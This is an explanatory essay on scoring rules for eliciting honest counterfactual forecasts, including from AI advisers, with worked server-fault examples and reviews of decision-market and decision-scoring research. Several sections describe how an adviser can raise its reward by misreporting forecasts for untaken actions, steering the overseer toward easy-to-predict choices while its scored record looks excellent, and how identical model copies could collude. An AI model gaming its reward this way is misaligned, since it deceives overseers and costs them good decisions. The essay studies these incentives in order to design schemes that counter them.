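# The exploration cost of honestly eliciting counterfactual advice from AI systems

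## Why forecasts about untaken actions are hard to reward

Counterfactual advice is advice about what would happen under each of several actions when the person asking can take only one. A company choosing between solar and wind energy wants to know how each investment would turn out, but it will see the result of only the one it makes, so the other forecast is never tested. Since the 1990s, economists and computer scientists have studied how to pay an adviser so that the adviser does best by forecasting honestly for every action, including those not taken. The question now applies to AI systems too, because developers have begun to train them on the accuracy of their forecasts.

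The overseer is the person or body that receives the advice, chooses the action and scores the adviser. The adviser is an AI system here and a human expert in the older literature. An adviser can sometimes raise its score by misdescribing an action, because the false description keeps the overseer from taking that action and discovering the error. The standard solution is to take every action some of the time, including bad ones. The exploration cost is the loss the overseer expects from taking inferior actions.

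### Scoring rules

In ordinary forecasting, the outcome always becomes known, and there has been a good way to reward honest forecasts for decades. A forecaster reports a probability distribution p, an outcome ω occurs, and a scoring rule S pays the forecaster S(p, ω). A forecaster who believes q expects to receive the sum of q(ω) × S(p, ω) over all outcomes. The rule is proper if reporting p = q maximizes that sum, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Strictness matters because a rule can be proper and still give forecasters no reason to be accurate. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flat payment of $5.

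The quadratic score is a strictly proper rule that is easy to check by hand:

S(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − (the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in p)

If a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain, reporting 70% scores 1.4 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. Exaggerating to 90% scores 0.98 if it rains and −0.62 if it stays dry, for an expected score of 0.50. Reporting 50% scores 0.50 either way. With two outcomes, reporting p while believing q lowers the expected score by 2(p − q)², so the forecaster does best by reporting exactly what they believe.

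An honest forecaster's expected score is also higher for more predictable events. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q, and reports q, expects a score of 1 − 2q(1 − q), which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 0.98 for an event with a 99% chance. This is harmless when forecasting rain, because a forecast can't make tomorrow's weather more predictable. It can cause trouble when the forecast influences which event is scored.

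### Forecast tables and voided bets

Advice on a decision needs a probability distribution over outcomes for each available action. Chen and colleagues arrange these distributions in a matrix, or forecast table, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. In their example, a company might be told that solar has a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The overseer then applies an announced decision rule, which converts the table into a probability of taking each action. The rule "take the action with the highest forecast chance of profit" would put probability 1 on solar.

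For the other rows, the economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Policy Markets* (1996) that people bet on the consequences of a choice, with the bets called off if the choice goes the other way. Hanson's example was that year's American presidential election. The price of bets on war that are called off unless Clinton wins estimates the chance of war under Clinton, and the price of bets that are called off if Clinton wins estimates the chance otherwise. A voter could compare the two. Hanson developed the scheme in a 1999 article under the name "decision markets". *My Best Idea* (2026) still ranks it above the rest of Hanson's work, while noting that organisations have only started to try it in the last few years.

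The proposal amounts to scoring the forecast for the action taken with a strictly proper scoring rule and voiding the forecasts for all other actions. Chen and colleagues show with a small example how this goes wrong. A company uses a market in which experts revise a public forecast in turn. Each expert earns the new forecast's score minus the score of the one it replaced. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3.

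This expert gets no reward for being honest. Once the expert corrects the solar forecast down to 1/3, wind looks better at 2/5, so the company invests in wind. The valuable correction is then void because the company did not invest in solar, and the expert has not improved the forecast for wind.

Now suppose the expert corrects solar's chance of profit to 1/3 and falsely reports that wind has no chance. The company invests in solar. The new forecast scores 2/3 of a point more than the old one if solar makes a loss, and 2/3 of a point less if it makes a profit. The expert believes that a loss has a 2/3 chance, and so expects to gain 2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of a point. The false forecast for wind doesn't lower the expert's score, because nobody builds the wind farm. The company gets a 1/3 chance of profit when it could have had a 2/5 chance with wind. Any forecast for wind below 1/3 would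 have had the same effect.

Voiding also distorts the forecasts of traders who aren't trying to manipulate anything. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses a case devised by the blogger Dynomight. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The organisers will reveal which kind B is, then flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the bets on the other. A bet on B therefore survives mainly if B turns out to be the all-heads coin, so before the reveal it is worth far more than 59 cents. When someone ran the experiment, traders did bid B well above A. Hanson argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives between the price and the decision, and that a well-run market can avoid this. That seems right for this bias, and Hanson adds that prices conditional on random decisions avoid it too.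 Better timing does not solve the problem of the expert in the energy market, who had all the information from the start.

### A lone adviser and its taste for easy questions

Even a sole adviser, with no one else's mistaken forecast to correct, can gain by misreporting. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) considers two actions, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance, and an overseer who takes whichever has the better forecast. If the adviser reports honestly, the overseer takes the first action, and the adviser is scored on an outcome as hard to predict as a coin toss. If the adviser reports 20% for the first action and the true 25% for the second, the overseer takes the second, and the adviser is scored on an accurate forecast of an outcome that is easier to predict.

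Othman and Sandholm calculated this with the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The honest adviser expects a score of −0.69 and the misreporting one −0.56. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) repeats the calculation with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is minus the squared distance between the forecast and the result. The honest adviser then expects −0.25 and the misreporting one −0.19. In both versions, misreporting halves the overseer's chance of success.

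Changing the formula does not get rid of this. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, restates Othman and Sandholm's general result: if the overseer always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike will reliably lead a single adviser to reveal which action is best. (A rule that pays more for the outcomes the overseer likes can do it, though what it buys is a sound recommendation and not an honest table.)

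Misreports of this kind are also hard to catch, because the false forecasts are all about actions that were not taken, so they are never scored. The scored forecasts are accurate over thousands of cases, which makes the record look excellent.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers use the term performative prediction for the wider phenomenon of a prediction influencing what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the examples of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently and so gets it watched, and of a traffic service whose forecast of a clear road fills the road with cars. They distinguish between predicting well by learning how things are and predicting well by steering them towards a state that is easier to predict. Making the forecast conditional on the action deals with part of this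 problem. Boeken and colleagues use a stylised epidemic in which a forecast of many Covid cases leads to social distancing, which prevents the cases, and a forecast of few cases has the opposite effect, so no single forecast can come true. Two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can both be correct, because each is conditional on how policy-makers react. This works where the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. If engineers watch a repair less closely because the forecast was rosy, for example, the forecast still affects the outcome in another way. Conditional forecasts also still let the adviser influence the choice of action, as Hudson stresses too.

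### When the adviser is an AI system

A human expert's score is paid in money, while an AI adviser's is used as a training reward, the number that a training algorithm adjusts the model to increase, or as a criterion for choosing which version of a model to keep. Using scores this way is already common practice for plain forecasting. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using five strictly proper scoring rules in turn as the reward. The average squared error of its forecasts on new questions fell from 0.186 before training to 0.165 with the best rule. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that adding a Brier term to the reward for correct answers similarly improves both accuracy and calibration, the match between stated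 probabilities and actual frequencies, in models that answer questions and state their confidence.

The answers to those news questions, such as the result of Portugal's February 2026 presidential election, did not depend on what GPT-OSS-120B forecast. But when a model advises on a decision, its forecast table helps determine which action the overseer takes, and therefore which row gets scored. If a training algorithm tries many tables on similar cases and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, it will reinforce tables that happen to lead the overseer to a predictable action, because those score higher on average. This happens even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

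Hudson lists several ways a model could come to steer in this way even if its developers never train it to. It might search over possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Selection between models, including commercial competition, might favour those that steer. Or a model trained only on historical data, which it could not influence, might generalise badly once its forecasts start to influence decisions. In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models with a reward that counted their influence on the decision. They became more accurate about the actions taken and less accurate across all actions, and the simulated overseer's results stopped improving early. Because Hudson deliberately built the influence into the training, the experiment is evidence about what happens when training rewards influence, but it provides little evidence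 about how often ordinary training does so.

### Ten thousand server faults

For example, an AI adviser might handle 10,000 server faults a year for a web services company. Each fault has four possible responses: restart the server, roll back the software to its previous version, reroute traffic to other machines, or wipe and rebuild the server. The adviser forecasts the chance that each response will fix the fault within an hour, and the overseer acts on the forecasts.

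The gap of a response is how much worse it is for the overseer, on average, than the best response. The gaps here are 0 for a restart, 1 for a rollback, 4 for rerouting and 100 for wipe-and-rebuild, in arbitrary units. The overseer does not know these figures exactly, so it asks for advice.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the situation occurs in practice. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a Microsoft service that predicts machine failures in the Azure cloud and draws a response at random from a computed distribution, for instance 60% for placing no new work on the machine and 30% for moving its work elsewhere. Microsoft's engineers had previously used a fixed rule, which left them unable to tell what a different response would have done. Over nine experiments in production,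 Narya cut interruptions by an average of 26% compared with the fixed rule. AI agents now take on such repairs themselves, with mixed results. In one test run in *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that maintain running services, an agent rolled back a faulty release three minutes after the fault began. In another, the coding agent Claude Code found the affected service but made three failed attempts at other repairs before the rollback, which came too late to help.

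Very unequal gaps are realistic too. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) calls the consequences of a wrong action "highly asymmetric", noting that restarting a service mid-task can corrupt its data and that a misdirected repair can spread an outage.

To illustrate the incentive, suppose that a fault still unfixed after an hour causes a loss of 20 units, and that each response adds its own fixed loss: 0 for a restart, 3 for a rollback, 8 for rerouting and 105 for wiping the server. The last column gives the average quadratic score for an honest forecast if the overseer takes the response in that row.

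| Response | True chance of a fix within an hour | Expected cost | Gap | Honest score if taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 70% | 6 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Roll back | 80% | 7 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Reroute | 90% | 10 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Wipe and rebuild | 95% | 106 | 100 | 0.905 |

Suppose the overseer takes the response with the lowest forecast cost and voids the other rows. If the table is honest, the overseer restarts the server and the adviser's average score is 0.58. If the adviser instead reports a 40% chance of success for a restart and 50% for a rollback, those responses appear to cost 12 and 13 units. Rerouting, which the adviser forecasts honestly, then has the lowest forecast cost, at 10 units, and the adviser's average score rises to 0.82. Over a year of faults the overseer loses 40,000 units, while its records show the adviser's forecasts coming true 90% of the time, as predicted.

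The adviser would earn its highest reward if the overseer chose wipe-and-rebuild, but it cannot make that happen. Even if it reported every other response as hopeless, their apparent losses would be 20, 23 and 28 units, far below the 106 for wiping. This overseer will therefore never wipe a server on bad advice, but it will also never learn whether the forecast for wiping one is accurate. Chen and colleagues prove that, in all but exceptional cases, honesty is strictly optimal for every row only if the overseer has some chance of carrying out every action. Here that includes wiping, which has a gap of 100.

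## Decide whether a recommendation is enough

An overseer who only wants to know what to do about a server fault doesn't need a full forecast table. It can ask the adviser to recommend one response, carry it out every time, and reward the adviser based on the outcome. The adviser then makes no forecasts about untaken actions, so it can't use false ones to justify a bad recommendation, and the exploration cost is zero.

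### A share of the benefit

The simplest reward is a fixed share of the overseer's benefit. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that asks an expert which investment to make and offers the expert a percentage of its profit. If the share is c, and the adviser expects action a to bring an average benefit of B(a), recommending a brings an expected reward of c × B(a). Because c is the same for every action, the adviser does best by recommending the action with the largest B(a).

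In the server example, the benefit of a response can be defined as 20 units, the cost of an unfixed fault, minus the overseer's actual cost. The average benefits are then 14 for a restart, 13 for a rollback, 10 for rerouting and −86 for a wipe. An adviser with a 1% share expects 0.14 from recommending a restart and 0.10 from recommending rerouting. Steering the overseer towards rerouting now lowers the adviser's reward, although it raised the reward when only accuracy counted. The share costs real money only if the adviser is a human expert, because an AI system's share is just a number used in its training.

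The overseer still has to measure the benefit afterwards, which a web services company can do from its logs. Hudson objects that in more general settings it is hard to specify what the overseer values, and that an outcome may change the overseer's values or its ability to report them. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the overseer only has to rate the outcome that happens, not assign a value to every possible outcome in advance. The second is serious, because an adviser would earn its full share for a repair that silences the alarm without fixing the fault, and so has an incentive to recommend such repairs.

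The argument above assumes an adviser that already has beliefs about each action. A model that learns only from its rewards has to recommend some rollbacks to learn that they are worse than restarts, and an overseer who follows every recommendation will carry out those rollbacks. The share removes the exploration needed for honesty, but the model may still need to explore in order to learn.

### Selling shares to learn the expected benefit

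A fixed share gives the adviser no reason to estimate how well the recommended action will go. Scoring its forecast for that action too would give it a reason, but could also lead it to recommend a bad action, as Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules*. Suppose the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 1/m on average for the best action and 1 for the bad action, so the adviser always recommends the bad action.

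Their general result is that no scheme for a single adviser fully escapes this. If the scheme always makes the best action the best recommendation, it can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of that action's outcomes, the expected utility, meaning the average benefit to the overseer. (The overseer can also strictly reward forecasts of evidence it will see privately before it acts, because the recommendation has no influence on that evidence.)

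Suppose two actions have the same expected benefit, but an honest adviser gets a larger reward for recommending the first because its outcome is easier to predict. If the second action becomes very slightly better, the overseer will prefer it, but the adviser's reward for recommending it will hardly change, so the adviser will still recommend the first. A scheme that always gets the right recommendation must therefore give an honest adviser the same reward for any two actions with equal expected benefit.

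The second step shows that a false forecast earns exactly as much as the true one if it gets the expected benefit right and gives some probability to every outcome that could really happen. For any fixed report, the average reward is a straight-line function of the true probabilities. It never exceeds what an honest adviser would earn, and it equals that amount when the report is true. An honest adviser earns the same amount under all distributions with the same expected benefit, so across those distributions the maximum is constant. A straight line that reaches a constant maximum partway along, without exceeding it, must stay at that maximum for its whole length, including at the true distribution.

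The overseer can still get an honest estimate of the expected benefit. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret every scheme that does this as a sale of shares in the overseer's project. Each share pays one unit per unit of benefit, and the price rises as the adviser buys more. Suppose the price starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching 14 at the fourteenth share. An adviser that recommends a restart expects each share to return 14 units, so it buys 14 shares. It pays 98 units (14²/2) and expects 196 back (14 × 14), for an expected gain of 98. The overseer can read the adviser's estimate from the number of shares it bought.

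The same sale can be written as a scoring formula. An adviser that reports an expected benefit m, and whose recommendation brings an actual benefit y, receives

m × y − m²/2

If the true expected benefit is B, the average reward is B²/2 − (m − B)²/2. The second term penalises a wrong estimate: reporting 10 for a restart instead of 14 lowers the reward from 98 to 90. The first term grows with B as long as B is positive, so an honest adviser earns most from the best action. It expects 98 for a restart, 84.5 for a rollback and 50 for rerouting. It would buy no shares for a wipe. The price schedule must be the same for every action, or the adviser would have a reason to recommend the action with the cheapest shares.

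In the server example, the expected benefit determines the whole forecast because there are only two outcomes. A restart with a benefit of 14 must have a 70% chance of success. With a third outcome, this is no longer true. Suppose a restart might also fix the fault but corrupt some data, for a loss of 60 units. A 27% chance of no fix and a 1% chance of corruption then gives an expected loss of 6, the same as a 3% chance of no fix and a 9% chance of corruption. An overseer deciding whether to keep extra backups would want to know which forecast applies, but the adviser would earn the same for reporting either.

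Oesterheld and Conitzer show that an overseer with several advisers has to pay each one by the same kind of scheme, unless the other advisers' information rules out some of what that adviser might report. Under such a scheme, the overseer can't let any adviser profit from the project's failure, which rules out short-selling the project's shares. The overseer also can't pay advisers for how much they change its mind, as prediction markets do. If two advisers' evidence implies the same expected benefit, the one whose evidence overturns the decision earns no more than the one whose evidence changes nothing. To address this, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each adviser's pay in advance, according to how much its information is likely to be worth.

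### When one adviser will give a full forecast

Chen and colleagues study recommendation rules, which are scoring rules that reward the adviser most for recommending the overseer's preferred action. They show that, for some overseers, such a rule also strictly rewards an honest forecast of everything that might follow from that action. This is consistent with the previous result, though it seems to conflict with it, because of which overseers it covers.

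Let G(p) be a number that says how much the overseer likes a distribution of outcomes p. Chen and colleagues prove that a recommendation rule exists exactly when some convex function G can represent the overseer's preferences. (They also require G to have a slope everywhere, which matters only at the edges.) Convexity means that a mixture of two distributions never scores above the average of their separate scores. The rule pays

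S(p, ω) = G(p) + G′(ω) − (the average of G′ under p)

where G′(ω) is the slope of G at p in the direction of outcome ω. An honest adviser expects exactly G(p), so it recommends the action whose distribution the overseer likes best. If G is strictly convex, meaning that it has no flat stretches, the honest forecast is also the only one that earns that much.

An overseer who wants the highest average benefit has a G with flat stretches. If G is the average benefit, m, the formula reduces to a plain share. If G is m²/2, the formula becomes m × y − m²/2, the share sale described above. Both versions of G are constant across distributions with the same average benefit, so the adviser has no incentive to distinguish accurately between those distributions. A strictly convex G belongs to an overseer who values predictability for its own sake and would dislike tossing a coin between two prospects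 it liked equally, and few overseers would describe their aims that way.

Boeken and colleagues found a way for an ordinary overseer to borrow some of this strictness. Their scheme pays the adviser the realised utility plus a small accuracy score:

S = U + Δ × S′

Here U is the utility and S′ is a strictly proper score for the forecast of the action taken, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The overseer must know that the average utilities of any two actions differ by more than Δ. The accuracy score can then never make up for recommending a worse action. The problem in the argument above arose because one action was only very slightly better than another, which a known minimum gap rules out.

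This makes the scheme what Othman and Sandholm called quasi-strictly proper. The overseer takes the best action, and the adviser strictly prefers to be honest about that action. The adviser gains nothing extra from its reports about the other actions, whether they are honest or not.

The smallest difference between any two responses to a server fault is 1 unit, between a restart and a rollback. An overseer could therefore reward the adviser with the full benefit plus an accuracy score worth up to 0.9 units. This gives the adviser a weak incentive to forecast accurately. If it shades its restart forecast from 70% to 60%, it loses 0.009 units on average with the quadratic score, while the outcome of a single restart can change its reward by 20 units. The overseer also needs to know the smallest difference before it asks for advice, but it may be asking because it doesn't know how the actions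 compare. Boeken and colleagues suggest using the scheme when the choice is whether to do something drastic, such as a risky operation, since the difference is then likely to be large.

### Two advisers in competition

Hudson drops the share and uses a second adviser instead. Both advisers fill in a complete forecast table. The overseer takes one action, a, sees the outcome ω, and gives adviser 1 the score

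S₁ = s(p₁, ω) − s(p₂, ω)

where s is an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule and p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for action a. Adviser 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign. With more than two advisers, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The overseer only needs to know which of the forecast distributions it likes best, and never has to put a number on the result.

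Subtracting the other adviser's score removes the incentive to favor easy questions. If both advisers are honest, each gets a net score of zero whichever response the overseer picks. An adviser can gain only by being more accurate than its rival about the action taken.

The overseer must also use whichever forecast it prefers when the advisers disagree about an action, and then take the action that looks best. Hudson proves (Theorem 2) that this combination is quasi-strictly proper if the advisers all know the true distributions. An honest adviser can never expect a score below zero. Since the scores sum to zero, every adviser must expect exactly zero in equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only its own report. The rest of the proof shows that any harmful lie would give some adviser a way to expect more than zero.

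Suppose adviser 2 exaggerates a rollback's chance of success to 100%, which makes a rollback look better than a restart. Adviser 1 can report the true 80%. The overseer believes the more optimistic forecast and rolls back, and adviser 1 gains 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 on average at adviser 2's expense. Now suppose adviser 2 understates the restart's chance of success as 40%. Adviser 1 can report the true 70%. The overseer again believes the more optimistic forecast, so it restarts the server, and adviser 1 gains 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 on average. Neither lie can be part of an equilibrium, so in equilibrium the overseer takes the best action and receives an accurate forecast for it.

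Advisers have less incentive to be honest about actions that aren't taken. Hudson notes that drastic lies about these actions are risky, because the rival can persuade the overseer to take the action and then collect the winnings. In the server example, adviser 1 can get a rollback chosen only by forecasting a success rate just above 85%, which is 5 points too high. Adviser 1 gains from this only if adviser 2's forecast is wrong by more than 5 points, so in equilibrium both forecasts for a rollback must lie between 75% and 85%. No forecast can make rerouting or wiping look cheaper than a restart, so the advisers can say anything about those two actions without being penalized.

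Hudson also describes a rule under which the overseer takes an action the advisers disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Any lie about an action can then lead the overseer to test that action, so in equilibrium both advisers are honest about every action and the overseer always takes the best one. But the slightest error counts as disagreement, so if the two forecasts for wiping a server differed by one percentage point, the overseer could end up wiping it. Hudson rightly treats this rule as a theoretical curiosity. In a more usable variant, the overseer averages the two advisers' forecasts, which works for anyone who maximises expected utility.

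Hudson proves that zero-sum scoring rules are also the only ones that can be quasi-strictly proper for every set of preferences without treating some outcomes as better than others, and concludes that incentives for honest advice are unlikely to arise by accident.

### Exploring only what the overseer would accept

An overseer may want honest forecasts for actions besides the best one, for instance as training data. With one adviser, it must give every action some chance of being taken. Hudson shows in Theorem 12 (Theorem 9 in the published version) that an overseer with competing advisers can limit randomisation to the actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth.

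The overseer must still judge each action by its most optimistic forecast, and its method of randomising must meet three conditions. Improving an action's forecast must not rule that action out, and worsening it must not rule out a different action. If an action is ruled out both before and after its forecast changes, the change must not affect the other actions' probabilities. The advisers are then strictly honest about every action that might be taken, and the overseer gives each action the probability it would have given with full knowledge.

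For example, the overseer might consider only responses that appear to cost at most 5 units more than the cheapest. That leaves restarts, rollbacks and rerouting. Using rollbacks and rerouting for 1% of faults each costs 500 units over the year's 10,000 faults. Including wipes at the same rate would add 10,000 units. Excluding them avoids that cost, but the overseer then learns only that wiping is too bad to consider and gets no accurate forecast for it.

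### The toy experiment

Hudson also tested competition in the toy experiment described earlier, where networks had learned to steer a simulated overseer. The networks based their forecasts for the eight actions on eight variables describing the situation, and a randomly generated network supplied the true probabilities. The overseer had random preferences and favoured actions with higher expected utility.

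Hudson compared the steering networks with two zero-sum versions. The first trained a network against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The second used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from one model. In both versions, forecasts became more accurate, both for the actions taken and across all eight actions, and the overseer's utility kept rising after it had levelled off for the steering networks.

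A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the influence from the training reward. The dropout version unlearned the steering faster and ended with more accurate forecasts and higher utility for the overseer. Hudson suspects that small disagreements helped training get unstuck by giving the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get its action chosen.

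These results do not fully test the theory. The simulated overseer gave every action some chance of being chosen, so the main experiments left out the case with no exploration. A robustness check in which the overseer considered only actions of above-median utility comes closer to the partial exploration of Theorem 12, and Hudson found no major change. The same was true of averaging the forecasts, using the Brier score, adding more advisers and training first on historical data.

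### Different knowledge and identical copies

Hudson's theorems assume that the advisers know the same things. Suppose both know that a restart works 70% of the time, but only adviser 1 knows that a rollback works 80% of the time. Adviser 2 thinks it works 50% of the time. If the overseer restarts the server, the two tie. Adviser 1 would rather compete on rollbacks, so it forecasts 86% for a rollback, just enough to make it look better than a restart. It loses 0.007 points by exaggerating and gains 0.18 from its rival's larger mistake, while the overseer loses an extra unit on every fault. The motive to steer has returned, but adviser 1 steers toward questions that its rival finds hard, whereas a lone adviser steers toward easy ones. Hudson leaves this problem open. The dropout networks disagreed slightly and stayed honest, which is encouraging only for small differences between advisers.

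Two copies of one model would know the same things, but they might collude. Zero-sum scores remove the usual motive, because the copies cannot raise their combined reward. However, two identical lies score zero against each other, just as two identical truths do. If each copy expects the other to answer exactly as it does, honesty earns nothing extra, and the scores would not discourage the copies from favoring an action they both prefer. Training against a frozen copy avoids this problem while training lasts, because any improvement in accuracy over the frozen copy earns a reward. The theorems do not address whether a capable model would keep competing with itself afterwards.

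A simpler way to use two advisers is to have one recommend an action in return for a share of the benefit, and the other forecast the outcome of that action for an ordinary accuracy score. Oesterheld and Conitzer give this as an example of a case where the second adviser can safely be scored on accuracy, because it cannot overrule the first. Like Hudson's basic scheme, this produces the best action and a full forecast for it, and the advisers don't have to know the same things.

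With competition, the overseer doesn't have to measure the benefit, though comparing whole distributions of outcomes may well be harder than rating a single result. Competition also works for overseers who care about more than averages, such as one that refuses any response with over a 1% chance of corrupting data, and it extends to the other actions the overseer is willing to explore. For a company that can count what each fault costs it, the simpler division of labour seems better unless the company needs to cover those other actions.

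### Which outcomes to ask about

A full forecast can lead to the wrong choice if it groups together outcomes that the decision-maker values differently. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, give the example of a company choosing between its old software and an update. The company values exceeding its target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. When the forecast lists all four outcomes separately, the old software is slightly better, with an expected value of 7.6 against 7.45. If the forecast groups the two successes together and the two failures together, and the company values each group at its midpoint, the update appears better, at 7.75 against 7.4.

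They prove that no scoring rule can reliably lead a single adviser to supply the simplest list that contains everything relevant to the decision. The simplest possible list puts everything in one group, which is sometimes right, and the overseer can't tell when it isn't. A scoring rule can work with two advisers. The first proposes a list and scores higher for a shorter one. The second may split the groups further, and if that changes the overseer's decision, the second gains and the first loses more than it could have gained by shortening the list. One model without memory can play both parts.

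Hudson and colleagues tried this with language models that proposed tests to help a weaker model judge which of two programs was better. When simply asked for tests, Claude Opus 5 supplied nearly 14 on average. When told to be brief, it supplied just under 2, but the judge made worse decisions. Prompts that described the competitive scoring and told the model to maximise its score led to fewer tests and more accurate judgements than the ordinary prompts. When the researchers trained eight open models on the scores, six came to use fewer tests, and accuracy stayed roughly flat for most. So language models can respond sensibly to competitive scoring, but the experiments rewarded useful information and did not test whether competition makes a model's forecasts honest.

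### What each request reveals

A recommendation is enough when the overseer can measure the result and only needs to act. The overseer needs more if they want to check the adviser's opinion of the other actions, or will need a fallback when the best action is unavailable. The table assumes each scheme's conditions hold.

| Request | About the action taken | About untaken actions | Main condition |
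|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation for a fixed share | That it is the best | That none is better | The overseer can measure the benefit |
| Recommendation with shares at rising prices | Its expected benefit | That none has a higher expected benefit | The overseer can measure the benefit |
| Recommendation rule with strictly convex preferences | The full forecast | That the overseer would like none better | The overseer values predictability in itself |
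| Utility plus a small accuracy score | The full forecast | That each is worse by at least the known gap | The overseer knows the minimum gap |
| One adviser recommends, another forecasts | The full forecast | That none is better | The overseer can measure the benefit |
| Two competing advisers, best-looking action taken | The full forecast | That none is better, with rough limits on forecasts for close rivals | The advisers know the same things |
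| Two competing advisers, some exploration | The full forecast | Full forecasts for actions that had a chance; for the rest, that they are too bad to consider | The advisers know the same things |

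## Randomise over the actions and weight the scores

An overseer that wants an honest forecast for every response to a server fault, including wiping the server, must carry out each response some of the time. It must also correct each score for how often that response is chosen, because with randomising alone the adviser can still use its forecasts to steer which response is chosen.

### An action that never happens

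Suppose two advisers agree about restarts, rollbacks and rerouting but disagree about wiping. One believes wiping a server fixes 95% of faults, and the other believes it fixes 30%. The overseer never wipes a server.

If both advisers submit the same forecast table, they expect the same score, whichever table it is. Each adviser's expected score is a sum over the responses of the chance that the overseer takes that response times the score the adviser expects if it does. The term for wiping is zero for both advisers, and the other three terms match because the advisers hold the same beliefs about those responses. A table that is best for one adviser is therefore best for the other. Strict properness requires each adviser's only best table to be the one it believes, but the two advisers believe different tables. No scoring formula can meet this requirement, since the argument doesn't depend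 on the formula.

Chen and colleagues use this argument to prove that a strictly proper scheme needs a decision rule with full support, meaning one that gives every action a probability above zero whatever the adviser reports. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight proves a similar result for futarchy, Hanson's name for governing by decision markets. Suppose a market cancels all bets if the final price falls below some cutoff. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen below the cutoff expect the same return from every bet, so they will pay the same price even though their estimates differ. Changing the payouts on the remaining bets can't make them pay different prices.

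### Randomising without weights

Suppose the overseer now takes the response that looks cheapest with probability 97% and each of the others with probability 1%, and gives the ordinary quadratic score for whichever it takes. An honest adviser expects 0.97 × 0.58 for restarts plus 0.01 × (0.68 + 0.82 + 0.905) for the rest, or 0.587. An adviser that understates restarts at 40% and rollbacks at 50%, so that rerouting looks cheapest, expects 0.813. The false forecasts now lower its score, but only in the 2% of cases where the overseer takes restarts or rollbacks. In 97% of cases it is scored on rerouting, which is easier to forecast.

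Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this. If nothing restricts how the forecasts influence the choice of action, an ordinary scoring rule can reward false forecasts even when every action always has some chance of being chosen.

### Dividing by the probability

The cure is to divide each score by the probability of the action that the overseer took:

S = s(P(a), ω) / R(P, a)

Here P is the forecast table, P(a) is its row for action a, s is any strictly proper scoring rule, and R(P, a) is the probability that the decision rule assigns to action a given the table. In the average, each action's term is R(P, a) × s / R(P, a), so the probability cancels. The average is therefore the sum of the expected scores for all the rows, as if the overseer had taken every action and scored every forecast.

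For an honest table, with restarts as the favoured response, the scores are as follows.

| Response | Chance that the overseer takes it | Score if it works | Score if it fails | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 97% | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Roll back | 1% | 92 | −28 | 0.68 |
| Reroute | 1% | 98 | −62 | 0.82 |
| Wipe and rebuild | 1% | 99.5 | −80.5 | 0.905 |

The contributions add up to 2.985. The adviser that understates restarts and rollbacks loses 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 on each of those rows, so its expected score is 2.625. It still changes the overseer's choice, but that no longer affects its score, because all four rows count in full whichever response the overseer favours. The drawback is that the reward varies widely, with rare scores around a hundred times the usual size.

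Chen and colleagues compare the overseer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect any question the assistant never marks, and will put too little work into rarely marked questions unless those count for proportionally more.

### Every scheme that works

Chen and colleagues also describe all the strictly proper schemes at once. Their Theorem 4.2 covers schemes in which the expected score of a table doesn't depend on the probabilities the overseer ends up using, which is what a market needs, since later traders can change those probabilities. Such a scheme is strictly proper exactly when the decision rule has full support and the score has the form

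S = G(P) − (the sum of G′ × P over all entries of the table) + G′(a, ω) / R(P, a)

for some strictly convex function G of the whole table. G′(a, ω) is the slope of G in the direction of the entry for action a and outcome ω.

Only the last term depends on what happens, so only that term needs the division. Its average over the draw and the outcome is the sum of G′ × Q, where Q is the adviser's true belief. The average score is therefore the height at Q of the flat surface that touches G at P. A strictly convex function lies above every such surface except at the point of contact, so the adviser gets its highest average score by making P equal to Q.

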